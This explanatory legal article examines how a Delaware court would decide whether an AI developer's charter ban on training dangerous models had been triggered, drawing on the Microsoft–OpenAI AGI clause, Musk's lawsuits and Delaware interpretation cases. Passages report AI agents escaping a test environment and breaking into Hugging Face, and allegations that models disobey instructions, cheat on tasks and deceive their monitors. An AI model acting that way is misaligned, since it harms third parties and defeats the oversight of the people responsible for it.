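# How a Delaware judge would decide whether an AI company's charter trigger for dangerous capabilities had been met

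## What is a capability trigger in a corporate charter, and who would decide whether it had been met?

A capability trigger is a clause in a company's charter that imposes a duty, such as halting training, once one of its AI models reaches a stated dangerous capability. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the document filed with a state to create a corporation. No AI developer is known to have adopted such a clause. If one did, and a stockholder disagreed with the company about whether a model had reached the stated capability, the dispute would most likely go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate matters. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic PBC, are run from California but incorporated in Delaware, and the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal affairs.

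### What a charter is

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a certificate of incorporation to state, among other things, the corporation's name, its registered office, the nature of its business and the shares it may issue. Section 102(b)(1) also lets the founders add provisions for managing the business and provisions that limit the powers of the corporation, its directors or its stockholders, as long as these do not conflict with Delaware law. A ban on further training of certain models would, on its face, be such a limit. The state keeps every certificate as a public record, so outsiders can read even private companies' charters.

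Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract among the corporation's stockholders and read it by the rules they apply to commercial agreements. Investors buy shares on the charter's terms, which determine what the directors may do with their money. The comparison is imperfect, since small investors never negotiate a charter and a majority can amend it over a minority's objection. The General Corporation Law gives the Court of Chancery power to hear suits to interpret and enforce charter provisions. A stockholder suing to enforce a capability trigger would have to show that the clause applies and that the company is not obeying it, but not that the directors were disloyal or careless.

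OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, a Delaware form for businesses that pledge to serve some public good alongside profit. Directors of an ordinary corporation manage it for the stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 to register its first public sale of shares, states that its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. That public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

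That duty leaves much to the directors' judgment. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought Anthropic's arrangements gave it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it was benefiting society. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. A balancing duty therefore permits directors to stop training a dangerous model, whereas a capability trigger would require them to stop.

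### Thresholds that a company sets for itself

AI developers already publish policies, called safety frameworks, that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A framework typically names an area of risk, describes a level of ability at which serious harm becomes more likely, and specifies the safeguards required at that level. Staff then test each new model and decide whether it has reached a threshold.

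OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, comes close to a capability trigger in substance. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that includes a former OpenAI employee and has campaigned against the company's restructuring, the framework commits OpenAI to stop further development once it assesses a model as having "critical" capability in biological and chemical research, cyber operations or AI research. An internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible for determining when a model crosses a threshold.

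In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to interpret a commitment of this kind that it had made itself. It paused some training and evaluation as its model Astra approached the critical level for cyber operations, and it later designated Astra as critical. The framework called for an update with safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not made the update, though it promised one on August 18, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards OpenAI applied to Astra as improvised. OpenAI may well have had good reasons for these decisions, but a stockholder who disagreed had no charter clause to enforce in court.

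In May 2026 the company had also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety statute, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. According to the advocates' comparison, the newer framework omits the commitment to stop development. The older one provides for outside parties to run evaluations, while the newer one provides only that OpenAI "may" seek their input. A published framework can have some legal force, since OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it fails to comply with the newer one. But the company wrote the text, and its management can change it without asking the stockholders.

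Amending a charter takes more. The directors must propose the change, holders of a majority of the voting shares must ordinarily approve it, and the company must file it with the state. Founders can set stricter requirements. In 2024, when AI Lab Watch published *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the certificate's provisions on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with power to elect directors, required a vote of 75% of the board plus a stockholder supermajority. From late 2025, the stockholder requirement was either 85% of the general voting power or separate majorities of the founders' shares and two groups of preferred shares.

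Even so, charters do change. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked at the filed versions, noted that Anthropic's 2021 certificate gave the company's purpose as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that every later version up to 2024 used different wording. How firmly a charter binds a company also depends on who holds the votes. Under the structure in its S-1, Anthropic's seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally. A capability trigger in a charter like that would restrain the founders only weakly unless changing it required a supermajority or the consent of another holder, such as the trust.

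### How close real charters come

OpenAI's charter has a safety provision because two state attorneys general insisted on one. They oversee charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a charity. When OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) recorded the terms on which that office would not object. One term is that the corporation's certificate must require its directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), a press release issued the next day, lists the same condition.

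This provision departs from the usual form. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) places it in Article III of the certificate that OpenAI Group filed on October 28, 2025. While the restructuring was still being negotiated, Not For Private Gain had argued that without such a provision the new corporation's directors would have no primary duty to the mission. The provision governs what directors may weigh when they decide, but it specifies no capability and no consequence. A judge applying it would therefore examine the directors' reasons and would not need to determine what any model could do.

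The other safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on that board but not the corporation's. Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment, and effectively has the right to approve the corporation's actions in that area. It can order the corporation to reduce a risk, and can even stop a model's release when the risk thresholds in force would allow it.

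Kolter testified at the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, so it does use its authority. Three things separate that authority from a capability trigger. It is discretionary: the committee may halt a release below the threshold, and nothing in the memorandum obliges it to halt one above. The power to halt, as the memorandum words it, concerns release, whereas the triggers discussed here concern training. And the right of approval rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation, outside the charter. (The memorandum even has its own forum. Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.)

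One OpenAI promise does have the form of a trigger. In the "OpenAI Charter", which is a statement of principles and not a legal charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general required the new corporation to adopt these principles to guide how it carries out the mission. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the pledge would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the corporation legally, and it is not there.

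The closest thing to a capability trigger in Anthropic's charter is a duty to give notice. AI Lab Watch, whose writer disclaimed any legal expertise, judged the charter to be standard apart from the purpose clause and the provisions on the trust, the board and amendments. A later pseudonymous post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), covers the charter as amended in September 2026. It reports that the company must notify the trust before certain acts, including the transfer of "a sufficiently capable model". This legal duty does depend on what a model can do, so the company and the trust could in principle disagree about whether a given model was capable enough. But the duty is only to give notice, and it applies when the company transfers the model, not when it trains the model further.

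The S-1 gives little sign that Anthropic intends to go further. Its cover page describes the company's governance, including the trust's power to elect a majority of the board, but doesn't mention a capability trigger. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, which is another body that exercises judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the full filing that Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to have AI improve AI. A company with those views has little reason to adopt a rule that would stop only its own training.

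Neither company's charter is known to contain a capability trigger. The evidence that there is none is good for OpenAI Group, because lawyers who opposed the restructuring searched its certificate for binding commitments. It is weaker for Anthropic, because the people who read its certificate were bloggers, and because its public offering brings new classes of stock and therefore a revised certificate. OpenAI may also go public, as Not For Private Gain cited reports in September 2026 of an offering planned for 2027 or sooner.

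### An invented example

There is no real clause to work from, so the rest of the discussion uses an invented one. To reassure the public, the founders of a Delaware company that develops large AI models put into its charter a ban on further training of any model that can break into a defended corporate network without human help. Some years later, the company finishes a new model and plans to keep training it. A stockholder sues, claiming that the model already has the forbidden capability, which the company denies.

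The founders could have drafted the ban in at least three ways. Delaware law allows all of them because it lets a charter provision depend on facts outside the charter, including a determination by any person or body.

A bare-fact clause would read: "The Corporation shall not further train any model that can, without human assistance, break into a defended corporate network." It names no one to decide whether a model qualifies, so if the parties disagree, the judge must find out what the model can do.

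A board clause would read: "The Corporation shall not further train any model that the Board of Directors determines in good faith can, without human assistance, break into a defended corporate network." The ban then depends on the directors' decision. In a lawsuit, the court would consider whether they made one, whether they made it honestly, and how far their conclusion is protected by the business judgment rule, the presumption that keeps courts from second-guessing directors.

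An evaluator clause would have an outside body, instead of the directors, decide whether the trigger had been met. It might read, "The Corporation shall not further train any model that the Evaluator determines can, without human assistance, break into a defended corporate network", and the charter would identify the Evaluator. The judge would then start from the Evaluator's finding, or from the fact that it had made none.

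The capability is plausible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 AI agents took part, ran code on the platform's production servers and stole internal credentials. A stockholder relying on the invented charter would call this proof that the trigger had been met. The company could answer that the charter refers to "any model", whereas several had acted together, and that its own staff had launched the evaluation from which the agents escaped. Both sides could agree on the facts of the incident and still dispute whether the ban applied.

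### How the Court of Chancery would try the case

The Court of Chancery is a court of equity and has no juries. Its judges are the Chancellor and several Vice Chancellors. Magistrates also hear some matters, and a judge can review their decisions. A single judge handles a case from start to finish, ruling on the early motions, hearing the witnesses, and deciding both the facts and the law. Most of the court's work concerns companies, so the judge assigned the hypothetical case would know charters well, but the job doesn't require any knowledge of machine learning.

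The case would begin with the stockholder's complaint. The company might immediately ask the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the clause would not apply even if everything in the complaint were true. If the case survived, each side would have to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath before trial. The stockholder would depend heavily on this stage because the company holds the model, the test results and the internal messages about them. At trial, the engineers and rival experts would testify and be cross-examined. The lawyers would then file written arguments on the evidence, and weeks or months later the judge would issue an opinion setting out the findings of fact, the reasons for believing one witness over another, and the legal result. The court can finish the whole process in a few months when a company has to act quickly.

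The loser could appeal directly to the Delaware Supreme Court, because Delaware has no intermediate court of appeals. The justices would not hold a second trial, but they would decide questions of law afresh, including the meaning of an unambiguous charter clause. They would uphold findings of fact if the record supports them and the reasoning is orderly and logical, and would defer even more to findings that rest on the trial judge's impression of live witnesses. They could therefore correct an error about what "defended corporate network" means, but a finding that the model could break into one would be very hard to overturn, even if the justices might have reached a different conclusion from the same transcripts.

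## Has a contract or a lawsuit already turned on whether an AI system had reached a threshold?

No court appears to have decided whether an AI system had reached a threshold, though a contract and a lawsuit have both raised the question. From 2019 to 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, but the two companies rewrote their contract before anyone had to apply the clause. In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left and become a rival, asked a California court to declare that OpenAI had already achieved AGI. His dispute with OpenAI went to trial on other claims, which he lost because he had sued too late.

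### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence would exclude anything that counted as AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the clause's wording from that announcement to the final one. Outsiders know the contract mostly through such announcements and press reports.

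OpenAI had by then published one definition of AGI, in its 2018 Charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A judge would struggle to apply nearly all of those words to a model. To apply "most", the judge would need a list of economically valuable work and a way to count it, whether by occupations, hours or wages. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker or the best one. If an AI system did a task well with an engineer setting it up and supervising it, the judge would have to decide whether that was "highly autonomous".

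A judge may not have had to do that work under the contract. According to Musk's *Complaint* (2024), the licence left it to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit to determine when OpenAI had attained AGI. If so, the licence resembled a board clause, and a court would have started from the board's decision.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a very different test. According to Willison, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The reported wording concerns the ability to generate those profits, so OpenAI would not necessarily have had to earn them first. A fact-finder would have needed a financial forecast, and experts would have argued about future prices, costs and competitors.

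Chancery judges are used to that sort of argument, since they regularly value companies from rival earnings forecasts. But the test had little to do with AGI as OpenAI's charter defined it. A system that was superb at one lucrative task might pass, while one that outperformed people at most work might fail because competitors had driven down the price. Founders drafting a capability trigger could similarly tie the ban to a score on a named test or to a dollar figure for damage caused. A judge would find either easier to determine than whether a model can break into a defended network, but the ban would sometimes miss a dangerous model or stop a harmless one.

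The clause changed again in October 2025, during OpenAI's restructuring. Under the new terms, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end revenue sharing between OpenAI and Microsoft, along with Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products, including models built after AGI, would last through 2032 whatever the panel found.

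A court hearing a dispute under those terms would have had to decide whether OpenAI had made a declaration and whether the panel had verified it. The judge would not have had to test any system unless one side challenged the panel's finding. How far a court may review such a finding depends on how the contract defines the panel's role. OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the standard they would apply.

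Under the October 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI. That arrangement could work in a commercial contract because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, which would have freed it from sharing revenue. Microsoft stood to lose, and the panel protected it against a premature claim. A company under a capability trigger would have the opposite incentive, because declaring its model dangerous would end its right to keep training it. An evaluator clause copied from the October 2025 terms might therefore never be used. The charter would have to let the evaluator begin on its own initiative or at a stockholder's request.

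In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The statement confirmed that the contract defined AGI, but did not disclose whether the definition used the OpenAI Charter's wording, the profit test or something else.

Two months later, the companies stopped tying their payments to whether the threshold had been reached. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that it would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. A judge would need only the date and OpenAI's accounts to settle a dispute about OpenAI's payments.

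Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the phrase about technological progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended. They are probably right, although the phrase applies only to the payments. The announcement did not mention the panel or the research rights that, like the payments, had depended on it. No finding by the panel is publicly known.

Microsoft's stated reason for the new terms was greater predictability. The partnership was worth many billions of dollars and neither company could forecast when the threshold would be reached, so they preferred fixed dates and a cap. The two companies could make that change by agreement, whereas a company that wanted to change a capability trigger in its charter would need its stockholders' votes.

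### Musk's request that a court declare GPT-4 to be AGI

Musk filed his first suit in San Francisco Superior Court on February 29, 2024. He claimed that OpenAI's founders had promised him a nonprofit that would develop AGI for humanity's benefit and share its technology openly. He said they broke that promise by keeping the design of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, secret and licensing it exclusively to Microsoft. The licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so Musk asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and is therefore outside the licence. He asked for the same ruling on "Q*" and other models OpenAI was developing.

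Few litigants have asked a court so directly whether an AI system had reached a threshold, and the evidence in the complaint shows how hard the question would have been to answer. Musk's lawyers cited GPT-4's scores in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and its 77% on an advanced sommelier examination. Those scores do not measure whether a model can do a lawyer's job, let alone most jobs. The lawyers also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. OpenAI would have pointed to the words "yet still incomplete."

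Another weakness was the definition of AGI. Musk's lawyers described it as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which is much easier to satisfy than outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. If the reported profit test had governed the licence, the examinations would hardly have mattered. The case for Q* was even weaker. It rested on a Reuters report that OpenAI staff had warned about a powerful new algorithm, and Musk's lawyers conceded in the complaint that "it is not clear what Q* is".

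By Musk's own account, the licence left it to OpenAI's board to decide whether the company had reached AGI, and the board had made no such finding. He argued that the board could no longer be trusted with that decision. In November 2023 the directors had dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and most of them had to resign when he returned days later. Musk alleged that Altman chose their replacements, that Microsoft approved them, and that they were "ill equipped by design" to judge independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A Delaware stockholder would probably make a similar argument if the charter left the decision to a board that had made no finding, and would need evidence for it. Musk made many of his allegations about the new directors "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for what a party believes but cannot yet prove.

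Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk withdrew it in June 2024, before the judge ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court that August.

When the federal case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, the court no longer had to decide the status of GPT-4. The claims were that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. These claims depended on what the founders had promised Musk and what he knew. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the lawyers submitted hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, along with the diaries of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

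Musk's side called the only expert who testified about the technology itself, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what he could tell the jury about the risk of human extinction. A Chancery judge would have similar grounds for keeping a trial over a capability trigger narrow, because by adopting the clause the founders would already have decided that the stated capability is dangerous enough to stop training. An expert could help the judge much more by explaining whether a model can break into a network than by predicting what might happen to humanity if it did.

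The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge could reject their answer. After less than two hours, they found unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury thought he had known enough by 2021. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's findings the same day, May 18, and said substantial evidence supported them.

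The judge and jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Musk complained afterwards that they had ruled only on "a calendar technicality". He announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but no ruling has come to light. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal under way in July, but that appeal is in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

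The finding about timing still took a three-week trial, because the jury had to hear what Musk knew and when he knew it. A defence that lets a judge avoid the question about the model may still require a full trial about what people knew.

### The suits over the Hugging Face breach

The suits that followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face concern the behaviour of models more directly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first on September 29 in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. LASST relies on California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, took data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

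To rule for LASST, a court would have to find that the agents entered the systems without permission and that OpenAI was responsible and had the required knowledge. Knowledge may be the hardest to prove. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If a California statute in force since January applies, OpenAI cannot argue in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

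Under the hypothetical charter, by contrast, the stockholder would have to show that the model acted on its own, and the company would deny it. Evidence of autonomy could therefore decide the Delaware case, even though it excuses nobody in San Francisco.

LASST may lose on whether it has a right to sue, before the court reaches any of these questions. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST has not been hacked, as far as it knows, and claims a right to sue under the state's unfair competition law. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST's claimed injury is having to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling on it has emerged.

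California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not face that difficulty. He sued OpenAI in the same court on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. His complaint covers more than one break-in. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies.

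Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models disobey instructions, cheat on tasks, try to deceive the systems that monitor them and attack third parties. If a court accepted all of this, its findings about the conduct of AI models would be more detailed than any judge's so far, but it would still have no threshold to apply. It would decide the nuisance claim by weighing the danger of the testing against its social value, and the other claim by asking whether OpenAI misled the public or let its agents enter systems unlawfully. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. As of November 17, the case consisted only of allegations.

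A finding in either case would give a stockholder some help in proving that a capability trigger had been met, since proof that a model broke into a defended network is excellent evidence that it can. But Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that an "even more capable pre-release model" took part alongside GPT-5.6, and neither suit requires the court to separate the work of the two. California can hold the company liable for both together, so the dispute over the charter's words "any model" would remain open.

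Four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case rests on the claim that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. A judge could therefore rule on it without deciding what level of capability the systems had reached.

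Eight states have requested an order that would eventually lead to a dispute over a threshold. Their suits, filed in October, seek to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If a judge granted the order and OpenAI then claimed to have met the condition, the court would have to decide whether it had.

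### How a Chancery judge could end the case without deciding the capability

Musk lost on timing, and Delaware law gives a judge comparable ways to dispose of a suit over a capability trigger.

Delaware courts refuse to rule on hypothetical questions or on claims brought too early, which they call "unripe". In *Stroud v. Milliken Enterprises* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court treated a dispute over proposed amendments to a family company's charter as unripe. A stockholder who sued because the company's next model would probably be able to break into networks would meet the same objection, because the model does not exist yet and nobody can test it. The company might sue first, asking the court to declare a planned training run lawful before spending a billion dollars on it. Delaware's declaratory judgment statute allows parties to seek a ruling before a breach, but they still need a real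 dispute with settled facts. The judge would weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of deciding on too little information.

That balance could favour an early hearing more often here than in most corporate cases, because a model might acquire the capability during training, while the court waited. A judge could also decide early what "defended corporate network" means, since that doesn't require a finished model, and leave the factual questions until there was evidence.

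The wording of the clause affects when a claim ripens. Under a bare-fact clause, the claim is ripe once the company plans to continue training a particular model that the stockholder says has reached the threshold. Under a board or evaluator clause, the company will argue that the claim isn't ripe until the directors or the Evaluator have decided whether the model has reached it.

A plaintiff can also sue too late. Under the doctrine of laches, a court of equity turns away a plaintiff who knew or should have known of a claim, waited unreasonably long to sue, and thereby harmed the other side. As a guide, Delaware judges use the statute of limitations for similar claims, which is three years for breach of contract. A suit filed after that is presumptively too late, and a much shorter delay can defeat a request for an injunction. A developer would have a strong argument that the delay harmed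 it, because it might have spent billions of dollars on a model while the stockholder held back a complaint that could have stopped the work at the start.

Strictly, the time limit runs from the breach, so a judge would have to know when the company first trained a model that had the capability. But if the stockholder alleges that the model could already break into networks in 2027, the company can reply, without conceding that this is true, that by his own account he should have sued by 2030. The Oakland jury reached its verdict in much the same way, by finding that any harm to Musk came before the cutoff date.

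Stockholders would have answers to a laches defence. Time does not ordinarily run against them while the company hides the facts, and test results are easy to hide. Training a newer model would arguably be a new breach, for which time would start again. Stockholders might also argue that an act the charter forbids is void, however long they waited to sue. In *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings* (2023), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a party's acquiescence could not save a transfer of ownership interests that the company's agreement declared void. But that precedent would fit a training run badly, because a court can treat a transfer as never having happened and cannot do the same with a physical process.

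If a court avoids deciding whether a threshold was met, the most likely reason is mootness, because AI developers replace their models so quickly. A court will normally dismiss a case if the dispute has ended before judgment. Even an expedited trial takes a few months, and OpenAI was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. If a developer had finished training the disputed model and moved on to its successor, an order against further training of the old one would accomplish nothing.

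The stockholder could amend the complaint to cover the successor, but the experts would have to start over with the new model. Findings about the old model would be some evidence, since newer models are usually more capable. They would not be conclusive, because the developer might have trained the successor for other work or tried to remove its hacking skills.

A company could also end the dispute itself, perhaps by pausing training. OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September 2026, and its spokesman cited the pause when Florida asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The court has not yet ruled. Judges are wary of dismissing a case over a temporary pause, since the defendant could resume the next day. Amending the charter to delete the trigger would be more effective, if the company had the votes, because the stockholder would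 then have no ban left to enforce.

Delaware courts make exceptions to mootness for questions of public importance and for disputes that would recur but always expire before a court could decide them. A dispute over a capability trigger fits both exceptions well. But a judge who applied one might rule only on what the clause means, which would guide the parties on the next model, without deciding what the old model could do.

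## What must the judge settle about the clause's meaning before hearing evidence?

Before hearing evidence about a model, the judge must decide whether the clause is valid and what its words mean. All three forms of the invented clause are probably valid. A clause that took its thresholds from the company's own safety framework, including any later changes the company made to it, probably would not be. Meaning is harder to settle, because the words "can, without human assistance, break into a defended corporate network" have several reasonable readings, and the same test results could satisfy one but not another.

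### How Delaware courts read a charter

The judge starts with the clause's text. In *Osborn v. Kemp* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that a contract means what a reasonable outsider would take it to mean, whatever the parties privately intended. Courts read charters the same way. If the text plainly covers any company's network, a founder could not narrow it by testifying that she meant only banks' networks.

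The judge also reads the document as a whole and tries to give every word some effect. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders had a right to vote on harmful changes to their terms, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The company planned a merger that would eliminate those terms, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the holders could vote, because otherwise the words about mergers would have had no effect. If the AI company's charter also banned the release of dangerous models "without adequate safeguards", a judge would probably infer that the founders had chosen not to make safeguards count in the ban on training.

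Delaware's corporation statute is also part of every charter. In *Chertok v. OnSolve, LLC*, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2026) found after a trial that a company had breached its charter by refusing to pay a stockholder for his shares in a merger unless he signed a release of claims. The duty to pay came from the statute, but the stockholder could enforce it as a term of the charter.

The judge considers evidence from outside the document only if the words are ambiguous, meaning that they have more than one reasonable reading. Disagreement between the parties doesn't by itself make the words ambiguous. In *BitGo v. Galaxy Digital* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court found that both sides had offered reasonable readings of a merger agreement's definition of audited financial statements, and sent the case back so that the trial judge could consider outside evidence.

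Such evidence can include earlier drafts, negotiations and how others in the industry use the words. In *Airgas v. Air Products* (2010), the justices decided when directors' terms ended under a charter that referred to the "annual meeting" in the third year after their election. They found the wording ambiguous, looked at how other companies and standard legal forms used similar language, and concluded that directors were entitled to terms of about three years. The comparable evidence for a capability trigger would be how AI evaluators and security professionals used the words when the company adopted the clause.

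Ambiguity makes it harder for the company to end the case early. In *Terrell v. Kiromic* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a dismissal because the clause the company relied on had more than one reasonable reading. But an ambiguous text doesn't always require a trial. *Salama v. Simon* (2024) concerned the vote needed to amend a charter. The judge found both readings of the governing statute reasonable and examined outside evidence, but still treated the dispute as a legal question that could be resolved on written motions.

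One judge decides both law and fact in the Court of Chancery, so the distinction mostly affects when the judge answers a question and how freely the Delaware Supreme Court can revisit the answer on appeal.

### When investors never negotiated the wording

Evidence about the drafting is most useful when both sides took part in it. Here the founders wrote the clause, and most stockholders bought their shares later. In *SI Management v. Wininger* (1998), the managing partner had drafted the partnership agreement without the investors, so the Delaware Supreme Court refused to consider evidence of what the partner had meant and read the ambiguous term against the partner. The court took a similar approach to the terms of preferred stock in *Kaiser Aluminum v. Matheson* (1996), asking what investors who bought the shares could reasonably have expected.

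On that approach, the founders' private emails about the trigger would count for little. The company's public explanation of the clause, especially in documents it used to sell shares, would be better evidence of what a buyer could expect. Large investors who had bargained over the clause in a funding round, however, would have a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt. In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held stockholders to their agreement to give up a statutory right, stressing that they were sophisticated, had lawyers and had bargaining power.

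Unlike Kaiser's investors, who wanted the same thing from the disputed term, the AI company's stockholders may want opposite things from the trigger. Some may have bought because the company promised to stop, and others because they expected it to keep building better models. "The reasonable expectations of investors" may therefore not favour either side.

The company could also cite *Centaur Partners v. National Intergroup* (1990), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that a charter provision requiring more than a majority vote must be clear and unambiguous, because it lets a minority block the majority. A trigger lets one stockholder ask a court to stop what the directors and most other stockholders want, so a judge might demand similar clarity. But the analogy is imperfect, because the trigger doesn't take away anyone's vote, and the majority can remove it by amending the charter.

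### Facts and provisions outside the charter

Section 102(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets most charter provisions depend on "facts ascertainable outside such instrument". These "facts" include any event, including "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation". The charter itself must fix a few items, such as the company's name and the number of shares it may issue, but a ban on training is not one of them.

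The statute requires the charter to set out clearly and explicitly how the outside facts operate. The evaluator clause meets this requirement because a finding that a model has the capability triggers the ban. A clause telling the directors to "have regard to" the Evaluator's findings might not, because it leaves the effect of a finding unclear.

The company would probably have a weak argument if it claimed that a bare-fact clause fails because nobody can reliably ascertain whether a model can break into a network. Courts regularly establish disputed facts, and a fact can be ascertainable even if finding it takes a trial.

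In *Seavitt v. N-able, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) set an important limit on section 102(d). Before the software firm SolarWinds spun off N-able in July 2021, the private equity firms Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo had N-able sign a contract giving them a veto over large acquisitions, heavy borrowing and the hiring or firing of the chief executive. Under the law that applied, such heavy restrictions on the directors' authority had to be in the charter. N-able's charter did not contain them, but three of its provisions were expressly "subject to" the contract. N-able argued that this phrase brought the contract's terms into the charter.

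Laster rejected the argument, beginning with the text of the statute. A fact is something that exists or happens, while a provision is a clause in a legal document. Section 102(d) allows a charter's own provisions to depend on outside facts, but it doesn't allow the charter to incorporate provisions written elsewhere.

Laster also relied on the fact that charters are publicly filed, while a private company does not have to publish its contracts. N-able replied that its agreement was public and that stockholders of other companies could demand a copy. Laster answered that making an agreement public doesn't cure a violation of the statute. A stockholder would first have to suspect that a contract existed, and then keep asking whether it had changed.

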